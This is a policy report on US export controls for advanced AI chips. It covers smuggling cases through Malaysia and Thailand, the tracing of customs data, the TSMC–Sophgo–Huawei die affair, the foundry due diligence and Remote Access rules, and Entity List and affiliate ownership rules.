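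The Janford Realtor case began with a sale inside the United States, as Hao Global's did. Bitworks, an Alabama hardware distributor, legally bought Nvidia chips and sold them to Janford Realtor, a Florida company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China*. The defendants allegedly shipped 400 A100s to China through Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. SFist's *East Bay Man at Center of Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia Supercomputers* (2025) reports that agents stopped two later exports that were to go through Thailand, one of 50 H200s and the other of 10 Hewlett Packard supercomputers containing H100s. The US Department of Justice's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested* dates the conspiracy from September 2023 to November 2025.

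| Case | Alleged amount | Route | Main charges | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life | US$390 million | Singapore to Malaysia | Fraud by false representation | Further charges, July 2026 |
| Earthmade | More than $300 million | US to Malaysia and Singapore, then China | Export conspiracy, smuggling, money laundering conspiracy | Arrest, October 2026 |
| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars | US to Singapore and Malaysia, then China | Violating the Export Control Reform Act | Arrests, August 2025; no pleas at the first hearing |
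| Janford Realtor | $3.89 million | US to Malaysia and Thailand, then China | Export conspiracy | Arrests, November 2025 |

As in the Super Micro case, the three American prosecutions depend on whether the sellers already intended the shipments for China. The best evidence of that intent was in emails and phones that agents usually searched long after the servers had shipped.

### Tracing chips through customs data

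Investigators outside government can search trade records. Data companies make some countries' customs data available to the public, often with an entry for each shipment that gives the date, sender, recipient, description and declared value. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, combined such data with Chinese government records and corporate records. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

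*China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by the open-source investigation group All Eyes on Wagner, shows how this kind of tracing works. The group started from entries that named the A100 or H100 and found that Etron Vietnam Technologies had sent 8 A100s to a company in Hong Kong in July 2024 and 16 more in October. It then linked the sender to a website belonging to a Chinese company, Etron Global. In all, it traced six shipments worth $642,060 to two Chinese companies.

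An entry like this is good evidence that somebody declared A100s for Hong Kong on a certain date. That shipment would have required a license, which BIS usually denies. The entry does not show whether the sender had a license, whether the box held what the form listed, or who used the chips. A faulty chip returned for repair could produce a similar entry. BIS can check its own files for a license, so these records are more useful to it as leads than to the public as proof.

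The bigger limitation is that C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the customs documents, so its method would miss mislabeled goods such as Hao Global's boards, which left New York as "adapters". C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the real volume. The 50 shipments average $268,000, or roughly one eight-chip server each at Earthmade's price, and together they are worth less than a twentieth of the value of what Lui alone allegedly sent.

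Total trade figures don't depend on the export form naming the chip, but they are harder to interpret. Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, almost as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. The article treats this as support for a lawyer's account of Chinese companies buying chips through local subsidiaries. That may be right, but Malaysia was also building data centers very quickly, and buyers everywhere had reason to hurry before the AI Diffusion Rule's deadline in May. Export totals also don't show whether servers stayed in Malaysia or were soon shipped elsewhere.

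### Malaysia's permit and the missing list of importers

In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice to the authorities for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. The rule covers shipments from Malaysia to China, the step in the Earthmade case that US officials were least able to see. It also gives Malaysian customs its own grounds to stop a shipment, without having to decide whether someone has broken US law.

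Officials struggle to catch a company that exports chips without applying for a permit unless they know which companies have chips to export. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on December 1, 2026, that "we do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked Washington for a list of buyers so that customs officers can check whether the equipment later leaves the country.

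Malaysia also plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported in November 2026. Asking for both is sensible because regulators can compare them. The chips in 1,000 eight-chip H100 servers can draw up to 5.6 megawatts, before cooling, so if a company reports importing them but uses a tenth of that electricity, regulators would have reason to ask why. A construction delay or a lack of customers could explain the gap. However, a transshipment company with no data center might not have to report anything, and companies of this kind allegedly paid Earthmade.

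The United States may not have had a complete list to give. There are export filings for servers shipped from California, but not for most of those shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia before November 2026. BIS's new rule will start to fill that gap.

### The license requirement for five countries

Since November 19, 2026, the Remote Access Rule has required a license to send advanced computing chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS describes all five as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and reviews applications case by case. According to National Law Review, it considers US security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's own export controls, and the country's cooperation with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian company's application may therefore depend partly on how well its government controls exports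 and works with BIS.

A&O Shearman notes that goods already in transit when BIS published the rule could continue under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the rule.

The main exemption is for recipients with a headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States. An exporter can still ship chips to an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia without a license, provided it reports each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month. The report must name the parties, their ultimate parents, any additional end users and the destination. It must also list the product, its classification and TPP, the quantity and the date.

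These reports arrive after the chips have been delivered. For example, a shipment on December 2, 2026 would not have to be reported until January 4, 2027. The reports are still much better than the records BIS had before, because they name the end user as well as the consignee and cover shipments that were never in the United States.

The exemption is generous because it assumes that an American parent company makes diversion less likely, and these cases don't support that assumption. The defendants, Earthmade, ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor, are all American companies. As law firms summarize the rule, a Malaysian subsidiary of any of them could have received servers without a license by filing the reports. Sending the servers on to China would still have been illegal, and a false report would have given prosecutors another charge. But it would be safer for BIS to limit the exemption to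 companies that can show they run data centers.

The rule also restores the license requirement that took effect in November 2023 and that the AI Diffusion Rule replaced. That requirement covers Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for some close partners. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists the countries covered in 2023, which include Afghanistan, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Zimbabwe.

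A July 2026 rule gives the United Arab Emirates "enhanced favorable treatment". According to Holland & Knight, shipments there need a license unless every party to the transaction is preapproved. BIS presumes that it will approve license applications for the other shipments. The exemption therefore depends on vetting particular companies, rather than on where the parent company has its headquarters, as in Malaysia.

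| Where an ordinary local buyer is | License needed? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and the rest of Group D:5 | Yes | Presumption of denial, except for some less powerful chips for China and Macau |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes | Case by case |
| Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and others in Groups D:1 and D:4 | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless all parties are preapproved | Presumption of approval |
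| India, Japan | No | Not applicable |

"Ordinary" here means a buyer with no Chinese parent company and no plan to send the chips elsewhere. The rule's separate control on data centers with Chinese customers applies in every country.

### Is a country-wide license worth its cost?

The best argument for the license requirement is that it makes the first shipment easier to judge. If Lui had sent 27 servers to Kuala Lumpur without a license under this rule, the shipment itself would have been a violation, and prosecutors would not have needed an email about China to show that it was unauthorized. If he had applied for a license, BIS could have asked, before the servers left California, why a transshipment company wanted 70 of them.

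The requirement would have been less effective against mislabeled goods. ALX allegedly mislabeled a December 2024 shipment to hide that its chips needed a license for China, and it could have done the same for Malaysia. A license officer sees only what an applicant submits, and Company-1 in the Super Micro case could have sent BIS the false leases it allegedly had ready for its supplier.

Honest buyers bear most of the burden. Dyah Ayu, an Indonesian economic researcher, expects investors to wait for clearer rules, delay final decisions or add capacity gradually, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*. In The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026), the consultant Maxwell Abbott says Nvidia may become more cautious and sell fewer advanced chips in the region. Both made these predictions the week BIS announced the rule, and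 nobody yet knows how long licenses will take. The burden will be uneven, though, because the exemption spares American data centers in Malaysia the wait for BIS that their Malaysian-owned competitors face.

Local companies that can't get Nvidia chips quickly might buy Chinese ones. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, made this argument against the AI Diffusion Rule, warning that broad restrictions could help China build an alternative set of AI technologies. The danger seems smaller now because the new requirement covers far fewer countries, but it remains real in Malaysia, which CSIS said was on course to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026.

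The choice of countries as a whole is harder to defend. Malaysia appears in every case in the first table, Singapore in three of them, and Thailand in both the Janford and Super Micro cases. Indonesia is linked through Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Indonesian police reportedly searched its Indonesian subsidiary for chips, though the police deny it. None of these cases went through Brazil. BIS may have intelligence about Brazil that it can't publish, but it has given little explanation to Brazilian buyers who now have to wait for a license.

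India is not among the five and was not on the 2023 list, although C4ADS names it as one of three countries that restricted chips passed through. Vietnam, another of the three, has an easier standard of review than Malaysia. A middleman who finds Malaysia too difficult could set up in India or Vietnam instead. Finding new freight companies and creating new front companies would take time and money. But the delay may not be long, since ALX started business shortly after the first chip controls took effect.

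Vietnam also suggests that license requirements have limits. BIS had required licenses there for eight months when Etron Vietnam sent its first A100s to Hong Kong. The shipments were tiny compared with those in the Malaysian cases. That could be because licensing keeps out the bulk trade, but it could equally be because larger Vietnamese shipments had false descriptions.

In case the trade moves, BIS's rules let the Secretary of Commerce add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower standing in the export control system, and Entity List designations for the people and companies involved. These threats may persuade a government that has been ignoring evasion to cooperate more. They would make little sense for Malaysia, whose trade minister is asking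 for the importers' names so that he can check on them.

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) recommends stronger verification of intermediaries and closer cooperation between BIS and Southeast Asian governments. Checking resellers and freight companies would cost less than licensing every purchase in a country, and the checks would still apply if a middleman moved from Kuala Lumpur to Mumbai. But BIS would need far more inspectors abroad than it has.

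## TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei: chips made in Taiwan that ended up with Huawei

A Chinese company that wants advanced chips can also design its own and pay a foundry to manufacture them. The biggest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, which also makes Nvidia's chips. The Chinese technology company Huawei was a TSMC customer until US rules cut it off in 2020. In 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's top AI processors, and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) made by TSMC.

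Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported the finding on October 22, citing people familiar with the unpublished teardown. It suggested that China still had trouble making enough advanced chips of its own.

### From the die to Sophgo

TSMC told the US government about the find and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo had ordered chips identical to the one in Huawei's processor, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024), which relayed a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. Chinascope reports that Sophgo is affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. Sophgo denied any link to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. The Commerce Department said only that it knew of reports of possible violations.

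A teardown is good evidence of who made a die, but it doesn't show how the die got to Huawei or what Sophgo knew. Two companies do not design the same processor by chance, so an innocent explanation would have to account for the match. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, so the US government evidently did not find such an explanation, though no court has ruled on the matter.

In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping Chinese customers certain AI chips made with a 7-nanometer or more advanced process. The nanometer figure refers to a generation of manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same area. According to a Russian-language report by TRT Global, the order came as an "is informed" letter, which the government had also used on Nvidia in 2022. The letter let the department act within weeks of the teardown, but it applied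 only to TSMC.

### How many dies?

The usual estimate is about 3 million dies. It comes from Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, and was reported by Reuters in April 2025. LatestLY repeats it from Reuters. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote in an August 2026 letter that Huawei had obtained "millions" of dies in 2023 and 2024 through Sophgo, which he called its front company. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* quotes the letter. Neither TSMC nor BIS has published a count.

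Huawei's later production is consistent with a total of around three million dies. Its next processor, the Ascend 910C, contains two TSMC dies, and Notebookcheck reported that Huawei was on course to make 653,000 of these processors, which would take about 1.3 million dies. Three million dies would be enough for 1.5 million processors if every die worked, but some are always defective. This is only a rough check because the production figure is a forecast.

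In response to a teardown of Huawei's 910C, TSMC said that the die inside was the one TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024, not a newer one, and that TSMC had since stopped producing and selling it. If so, Huawei could keep building processors from its stock of dies even after TSMC cut off the supply.

### The penalty that has not come

In April 2025, Reuters cited two people familiar with a Commerce Department investigation who said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle it (*TSMC could face US$1bil or more fine from US probe, sources say*, The Star, 2025). TSMC said it was cooperating and had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Notebookcheck later wrote that TSMC "got fined $1 billion", but Reuters had reported only a possible penalty, and BIS does not appear to have announced one by early December 2026.

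BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, according to Taiwan News, so a fine of the reported $1 billion would require transactions worth at least $500 million. Spread over 3 million dies, that is about $170 each.

Two settlements give an idea of what BIS might demand:

| Company | Value of the goods | Penalty | Penalty per dollar of goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | More than $1.1 billion | $300 million | About $0.27 |
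| Applied Materials, 2026 | About $126 million | $252.5 million | About $2.00 |

Seagate shipped hard drives to Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* describes how Applied Materials sent chipmaking equipment through South Korea to SMIC, China's largest foundry. A fine on $500 million of goods would be about $136 million if it were set at the same share of the goods' value as Seagate's, and the full $1 billion if set at the same share as Applied Materials'.

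From what is known, TSMC's conduct looks better than Applied Materials', which knew that its customer was SMIC and had received a letter from BIS about it. TSMC seems not to have known that it was working for Huawei, and it reported the discovery. These are reasons for a fine well below the maximum. But Jeffrey Kessler, who later became head of BIS, told senators at his February 2025 confirmation hearing that the reports about TSMC and Huawei were "a huge concern".

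### Why the dies already needed a license

Since October 2022, the foreign direct product rule had covered chips this fast if they were made with American tools and bound for China, even when a Chinese firm designed them and a Taiwanese firm made them. The rule applied whether the customer was Huawei, Sophgo or any other company.

Huawei's blacklisting was a separate control from the limits on chip performance, so an order that concealed both the chip's performance and its final user got past both controls.

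Even if Sophgo lied to TSMC, BIS could seek a civil penalty from TSMC, because strict liability applies to the license requirement for China. A criminal case would require proof that TSMC acted willfully, which nobody has publicly alleged.

### What a foundry could not easily see

In the rule it wrote after the Sophgo affair, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave several reasons why a chip's manufacturer may be unable to tell how fast the chip is.

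A foundry receives a design file, a detailed map of the shapes to print on silicon. Working out the chip's performance from this file is difficult, and BIS understood that a contract might forbid the foundry from analyzing confidential parts of the design. So the foundry mostly relied on what the customer said.

In October 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat a product as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. But a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can also exceed the performance threshold, and the warning didn't cover such chips. Dishonest customers could also use the warning to learn roughly what transistor count to stay below to avoid suspicion.

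Packaging causes another difficulty. After a foundry makes the dies, a separate packager (termed an "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test" company, or OSAT, in the rules) often tests them and seals them into finished chips. A customer could order modest dies from the foundry and have a packager combine several of them with HBM into a much more powerful chip, which the foundry would never handle.

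### The presumption, step by step

BIS responded with what is often called the foundry due diligence rule, which took effect on January 16, 2025. Companies had to comply by January 31. Under the rule, a foundry or packager must assume that an advanced chip is controlled until a party BIS trusts has shown otherwise.

1. The foundry looks at how it made the chip. The rule covers logic chips, which calculate rather than store data, if they use a "16/14 nanometer node" or a more advanced one, or a non-planar transistor design. A foundry always knows this about its own product.
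2. The foundry must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer made or marketed it for data centers. The second half matters because BIS has easier terms for some powerful chips meant for other uses, such as gaming.
3. The presumption falls away if the designer is "approved" or "authorized".
4. It also falls away if the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and Group D:5, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.
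5. An approved packager can give the same attestation, with the same limits.
6. If none of these applies, the foundry must treat the chip as a 3A090.a item and follow the license requirements for one.

The transistor count is an estimate that anyone with the right two numbers can check:

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the die

Transistor density here means how many transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter, not how many the designer used, so a designer can't lower the count by claiming to have left part of the die empty. For a package with several dies, the rule uses the total count across all of them.

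### Approved and authorized designers

BIS initially named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet, Tesla and the Taiwanese firms MediaTek and Realtek. The government had vetted them, so a foundry can rely on the TPP and performance density they report for a chip. Approval does not exempt a powerful chip from the export controls, so Nvidia's H100 still needs a license for China.

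BIS also approved 24 packagers, including TSMC, Samsung and the Taiwanese company ASE. No company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Group D:5 or Macau can join either list. BIS reasoned that such a company might come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

Authorized designers are a stopgap category for companies that BIS has not vetted yet. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which cover close US partners, and must not have a Chinese parent. They must also answer questions from the foundry, which sends the answers to BIS every quarter along with the chips' names and quantities. The questions include whether any party seems to be overpaying, and a "yes" that the foundry can't explain counts as a red flag.

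Under the 2025 rule, any designer that met these conditions qualified until April 13, 2026. A designer must now also have applied for approval, and its authorized status lasts only 180 days from the application.

BIS expected the rule to add just 375 license applications a year because chip designers would have ways to avoid needing a license. Foundries earn the vast majority of their revenue from designers in countries whose companies could be authorized, and other designers could turn to a packager.

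### One die, two designs

Suppose a chip designer in Shenzhen, neither approved nor authorized, orders a 300-square-millimeter die in the summer of 2025. At 90 million transistors per square millimeter, a round figure for a 7-nanometer process, the die counts as having 27 billion transistors. An approved packager in Taiwan then packages the chip.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Dies in the package | One | Two |
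| Transistor count | 27 billion | 54 billion |
| HBM | No | Yes |
| Can the packager attest to fewer than 30 billion? | Yes | No |
| Result under the 2025 rule | Presumption overcome | Presumed to be 3A090.a; license needed for China |

The foundry makes the same die for both designs. Only the packager can tell them apart, which is why BIS relied so heavily on the packager's word. If the designer had wanted the bare dies sent to an unlisted packager in China, Design A would have failed too, because no one BIS trusted would have counted the transistors in the finished chip.

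A die of 370 square millimeters counts as 33.3 billion transistors, which is over the limit in 2025 and 2026. Without HBM, it would have passed under the higher limit for 2027, but the memory condition means that it would have failed in any year if it had HBM.

The attestation removes only the presumption, so Design A is still a controlled chip if it is fast enough. At 300 square millimeters, it reaches the density limit of 5.92 at a TPP of 5.92 × 300 = 1,776. That is also above the 1,600 minimum, so a chip that fast falls under 3A090.a however few transistors it has. BIS considered such a case very unlikely below 30 billion transistors. If it did occur, the foundry would again be relying on the customer to disclose how fast the chip is.

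The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo order. Before 2025, TSMC could accept Sophgo's description. Under the rule, Sophgo could not have been approved or authorized because it was a Chinese designer. Moolenaar's letter describes the problem as exports of unpackaged dies, and a foundry that ships bare dies can't attest to a package it has not made. TSMC would therefore have needed either a license or an approved packager willing to count the transistors.

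### Doubts about the rule after May 2025

Outside China, the presumption depended on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, which left foundries unsure how much of the foundry rule still applied. Tom's Hardware reported that the administration had declined to enforce the foundry rule itself, but BIS's announcement covered only the AI Diffusion Rule.

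The doubt mattered mainly for deliveries outside China, for example if a designer in Malaysia asked TSMC to send it bare dies. Deliveries to China were still covered by the older license requirement. Moolenaar warned that a foundry might think it could fill an order like the Malaysian one without the checks. He also wrote that foundries had generally kept complying, and he suggested that BIS secure this practice through either written guidance or a new license requirement in § 744.23.

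Two senators, one from each party, had raised a similar problem in June 2026, when they called for tighter rules to keep foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). BIS had just confirmed that such subsidiaries needed a license to buy Nvidia's chips, but they would need Nvidia's less if they could have their own chips made.

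### What changed in November 2026

The Remote Access Rule adopted Moolenaar's second suggestion. According to National Law Review, Section 744.23 now requires a license to ship a 3A090.a chip of this kind to any destination for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized. The requirement no longer depends on the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS also went beyond what Moolenaar had asked for. It closed both transistor-count routes, the foundry's and the packager's, to designers located in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The change also covers designers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by ordering through a German subsidiary. BIS said it wanted oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

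In the worked example, the Shenzhen designer's Design A now fails, as does Design B. Design A's count of 27 billion transistors and its approved packager no longer help it pass. An independent German designer with the same chip could still use the packager's transistor count.

Within days, TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer got a US license, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. Chinese designers can generally still use the much older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC also told staff to look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, even when the order comes from a company in Taiwan, Europe or the United States. Publicly, TSMC said only that it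 would comply with the new regulations.

Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 19. Reuters could not verify how those orders worked. If the chips stayed under the limits, the designers were doing something BIS had deliberately allowed, though BIS has since decided that allowing it was too generous.

### Phone chips and Israeli designers

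The new restrictions affect many products that have little to do with data centers. TSMC, which makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, and Samsung both told consumer electronics customers that they were suspending some deliveries, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. An industry insider told the newspaper that the US government would probably license phone chips, but that waiting for licenses could badly delay production.

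A source quoted by Nikkei Asia complained that the rule covers phones, self-driving systems and other consumer products, and would "hit many emerging startups in many Asian nations". Chips at 16 and 14 nanometers have been around for about ten years. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays the complaint and adds that TSMC also held shipments for some designers outside China while it checked whether they complied.

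The presumption has covered chips of that generation since January 2025, so the scope is older than the complaint suggests. In November, designers lost the ordinary way of showing that a chip is only a phone chip. It is fair to object to that loss, particularly if BIS expects to approve most of the applications anyway. BIS could have lowered the transistor limit for these designers instead of abolishing it, so that the smallest chips would not need a license. A company could still lie about performance under a lower limit, but it would have much less room to do so.

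Israeli chip designers cannot be authorized because Israel is outside Groups A:1 and A:5, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved. None of the 33 companies on BIS's initial list has its headquarters in Israel. An Israeli company, unlike a Chinese one, can apply for approval, but it does not get the 180 days in which a Japanese or Taiwanese applicant can keep its orders moving. Until BIS decides, the company's foundry needs a license to ship any chip that the rule presumes to be controlled, even if the customer is in Israel and the chip will never go to China.

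## Blacklisted companies, their subsidiaries and military-linked universities

Huawei and Sophgo are on the Entity List, along with more than 3,000 other companies and organizations. A listing cuts a company off from most American technology, but it has usually applied only to the company BIS names. A legally separate subsidiary could keep buying until BIS named it too.

### How BIS lists a company

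BIS created the Entity List in February 1997 to deal with buyers linked to nuclear proliferation and later widened it to cover other threats to US national security and foreign policy, according to its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). The End-User Review Committee, with members from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who is listed. According to BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a party has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. It can add a party by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or change an entry. BIS does not have to seek public comment first, so a company may learn of its listing after the restrictions already apply.

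Each Entity List entry states which items need a license and how BIS will judge applications. Many Chinese entries cover everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary office computers. BIS may review applications case by case, under a presumption of denial that the applicant can try to overcome, or under a stricter policy of denial. Most license exceptions are unavailable. Some entries also carry a "footnote 4", which brings more foreign-made goods under the EAR when a listed company is involved.

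Blacklisting a company changes little for H100s, which already need a license for export to China. It matters much more for the ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment that other Chinese companies can buy freely.

Two other rules apply whether or not BIS has named the buyer. The military end-use rule, § 744.21, requires a license for certain items if the seller knows the items will help build, run or maintain military equipment, or that the buyer is a "military end user". That term covers armed forces and companies whose work supports military uses. BIS publishes a Military End-User List, but a company can meet the definition without being on it.

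The supercomputer rule in § 744.23 requires a seller to get a license for many chips and computers, including fairly ordinary ones, if it knows they will go into a supercomputer in China, even one that forecasts the weather. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, or 200 with 32-bit numbers, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. At Nvidia's highest 64-bit rating for the H100, 67 trillion operations per second, about 1,500 of the chips would reach the 64-bit threshold.

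| Rule | What triggers it | Does it depend on the seller's knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A listed party is the buyer, consignee or end user | Generally no |
| Military end use | The item's use, or the buyer's military role | Yes, unless BIS has named the buyer |
| Supercomputer end use | The machine the item will go into | Yes |

The main attraction of listing by name is that a seller can check a list in seconds.

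### Inspur's subsidiaries

Inspur, one of the world's largest server makers, began as a state-owned electronics factory, and Shandong province still owns most of it. BIS added Inspur Group to the Entity List on March 2, 2023. The US government said the company had sought American technology to build supercomputers for the Chinese military, according to The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*.

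But the listing did not cover an Inspur subsidiary that Intel and other American companies had been selling to, so they could keep selling it anything an unlisted Chinese company could buy. Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units* (2025) notes that executives from AMD and Nvidia faced questions about their dealings with Inspur after the listing.

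BIS took two years to add the subsidiaries. On March 25, 2025, it listed six, five in mainland China and Hong Kong and one in Taiwan, under a policy of denial. It said they had acquired or tried to acquire US-origin items for Chinese government or military supercomputer projects.

For the main server company alone, BIS listed eight other names and 19 addresses. Some of the addresses appear to be the same place. The entry includes 1036 Inspur Road, 1036 Wave Road and 1036 Langchao Road, all in Jinan, and Langchao, which means "wave", is Inspur's Chinese name. Sellers use software to compare customers with the list, and it can miss an unfamiliar translation, though the sale is still illegal.

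Days after the 2023 listing, Inspur also moved its official address, registering its main business at a building down the road from its headquarters. When a New York Times reporter visited in 2026, a security guard said that few people worked there and that Inspur was really based at the industrial park nearby. The move was less useful than the Times suggests when it describes the list as applying to a specific name and address. As BIS explains the old standard, a listing also covered a company's branches in the same country, even under another name, unless they were legally distinct. A new address could still confuse a seller's software, but a buyer could avoid the listing altogether by forming a new company.

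BIS listed Sugon, another Chinese server maker, in June 2019 for building supercomputers that military users operate. The agency took almost six more years to list four companies that it said had provided significant manufacturing for Sugon. BIS listed them in the same notice as the Inspur subsidiaries, for helping to develop very large supercomputers.

### Aivres and Maginfra

BIS did not list Aivres Systems, an Inspur subsidiary in Silicon Valley formerly called Inspur Systems. Court filings describe it as an indirect subsidiary of one of the companies listed in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers and equipment with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The New York Times and the data firm ImportGenius calculated these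 figures from trade records. The recipients included data centers that serve Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

The records do not show that Aivres illegally sent chips to China. Federal officials have begun looking into Aivres's business. Nvidia said it sells to well-known partners who work with it to follow the export rules.

Aivres has an advantage over Inspur's foreign subsidiaries because it is an American company. Nvidia's deliveries to it in California are not exports. When Aivres ships servers to Malaysia, the Entity List and the headquarters test depend on who receives them, not on who owns the exporter. BIS probably can't add Aivres to the Entity List, since the Export Control Reform Act authorizes a list of "foreign persons". BIS could issue a denial order, which takes away a company's right to export, but it normally does that after a conviction or to prevent an imminent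 violation. Aivres would break the law if it bought restricted goods for its listed parent, but investigators would have to prove that it had.

Maginfra, a Chinese company founded in 2025, is harder to connect to Inspur. It imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months, including over 1,500 whose prices suggest they were high-end AI machines. The trade entries do not describe the chips inside. The supplier was a Malaysian electronics firm that also does business with several Inspur companies.

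Maginfra has no direct link to Inspur on paper. But it is government-owned and down the street from Inspur's headquarters, and people who have worked for Inspur filed many of its patents. A reporter who went to Maginfra's listed address found a small locked room with a few chairs and empty desks. All this would be a strange coincidence if the companies were unrelated, but it doesn't prove that Inspur controls Maginfra, and the US government has approved a license for Maginfra to buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

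When the Times published its investigation in September 2026, BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List for ten months, the longest such gap in 18 years. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the Commerce Department no longer wanted to pursue cases involving China or Nvidia. A White House official replied that the administration had the most rigorous export controls in modern history. The gap ended in November, when BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies, as Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reported.

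### The Affiliates Rule

BIS's Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, automatically extended a listed party's restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed parties. It also applied to companies owned by parties on the Military End-User List and by certain parties under Treasury sanctions. BIS took the 50 percent test from the Treasury, which has used it in sanctions for years.

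BIS now required sellers to find out who owned their customers, as well as check the customers' names, and made them strictly liable for mistakes. A seller that knew a listed party owned part of a customer, but did not know how much, had to determine the share, get a license or find an exception that applied. A large minority stake or shared directors did not trigger the restrictions, but counted as a red flag.

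The ownership calculation works in two steps. Suppose two listed companies, A and B, own 40 percent and 12 percent of company C. BIS adds their stakes together:

40% + 12% = 52%

C is therefore covered, although neither A nor B owns a majority of it. If A faces a presumption of denial and BIS reviews B's applications case by case, A's stricter terms apply to C.

If C owns half of company D, D is covered too, because BIS counts the whole stake held by a covered company and so treats D as 50 percent owned by a restricted company. BIS does not multiply the stakes along the chain, which would give A and B an economic interest of only 26 percent in D (52% × 50%). Baker McKenzie cites a BIS answer about a similar chain, in which a listed company owned half of one company, which owned half of another.

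The same method can miss a much bigger interest. The law firm Davis Polk gives an example from the Treasury's version. A listed company owns 49 percent of one company, which owns 60 percent of a second. The listed company owns the other 40 percent of the second company directly. Its total economic interest in the second company is:

40% + (49% × 60%) = 69.4%

The second company is still not covered. Because the first company is just below the threshold, its 60 percent stake doesn't count, and the listed company's direct 40 percent stake is too small. Davis Polk thinks BIS would probably do the same, though BIS has not explicitly addressed this case in its published answers.

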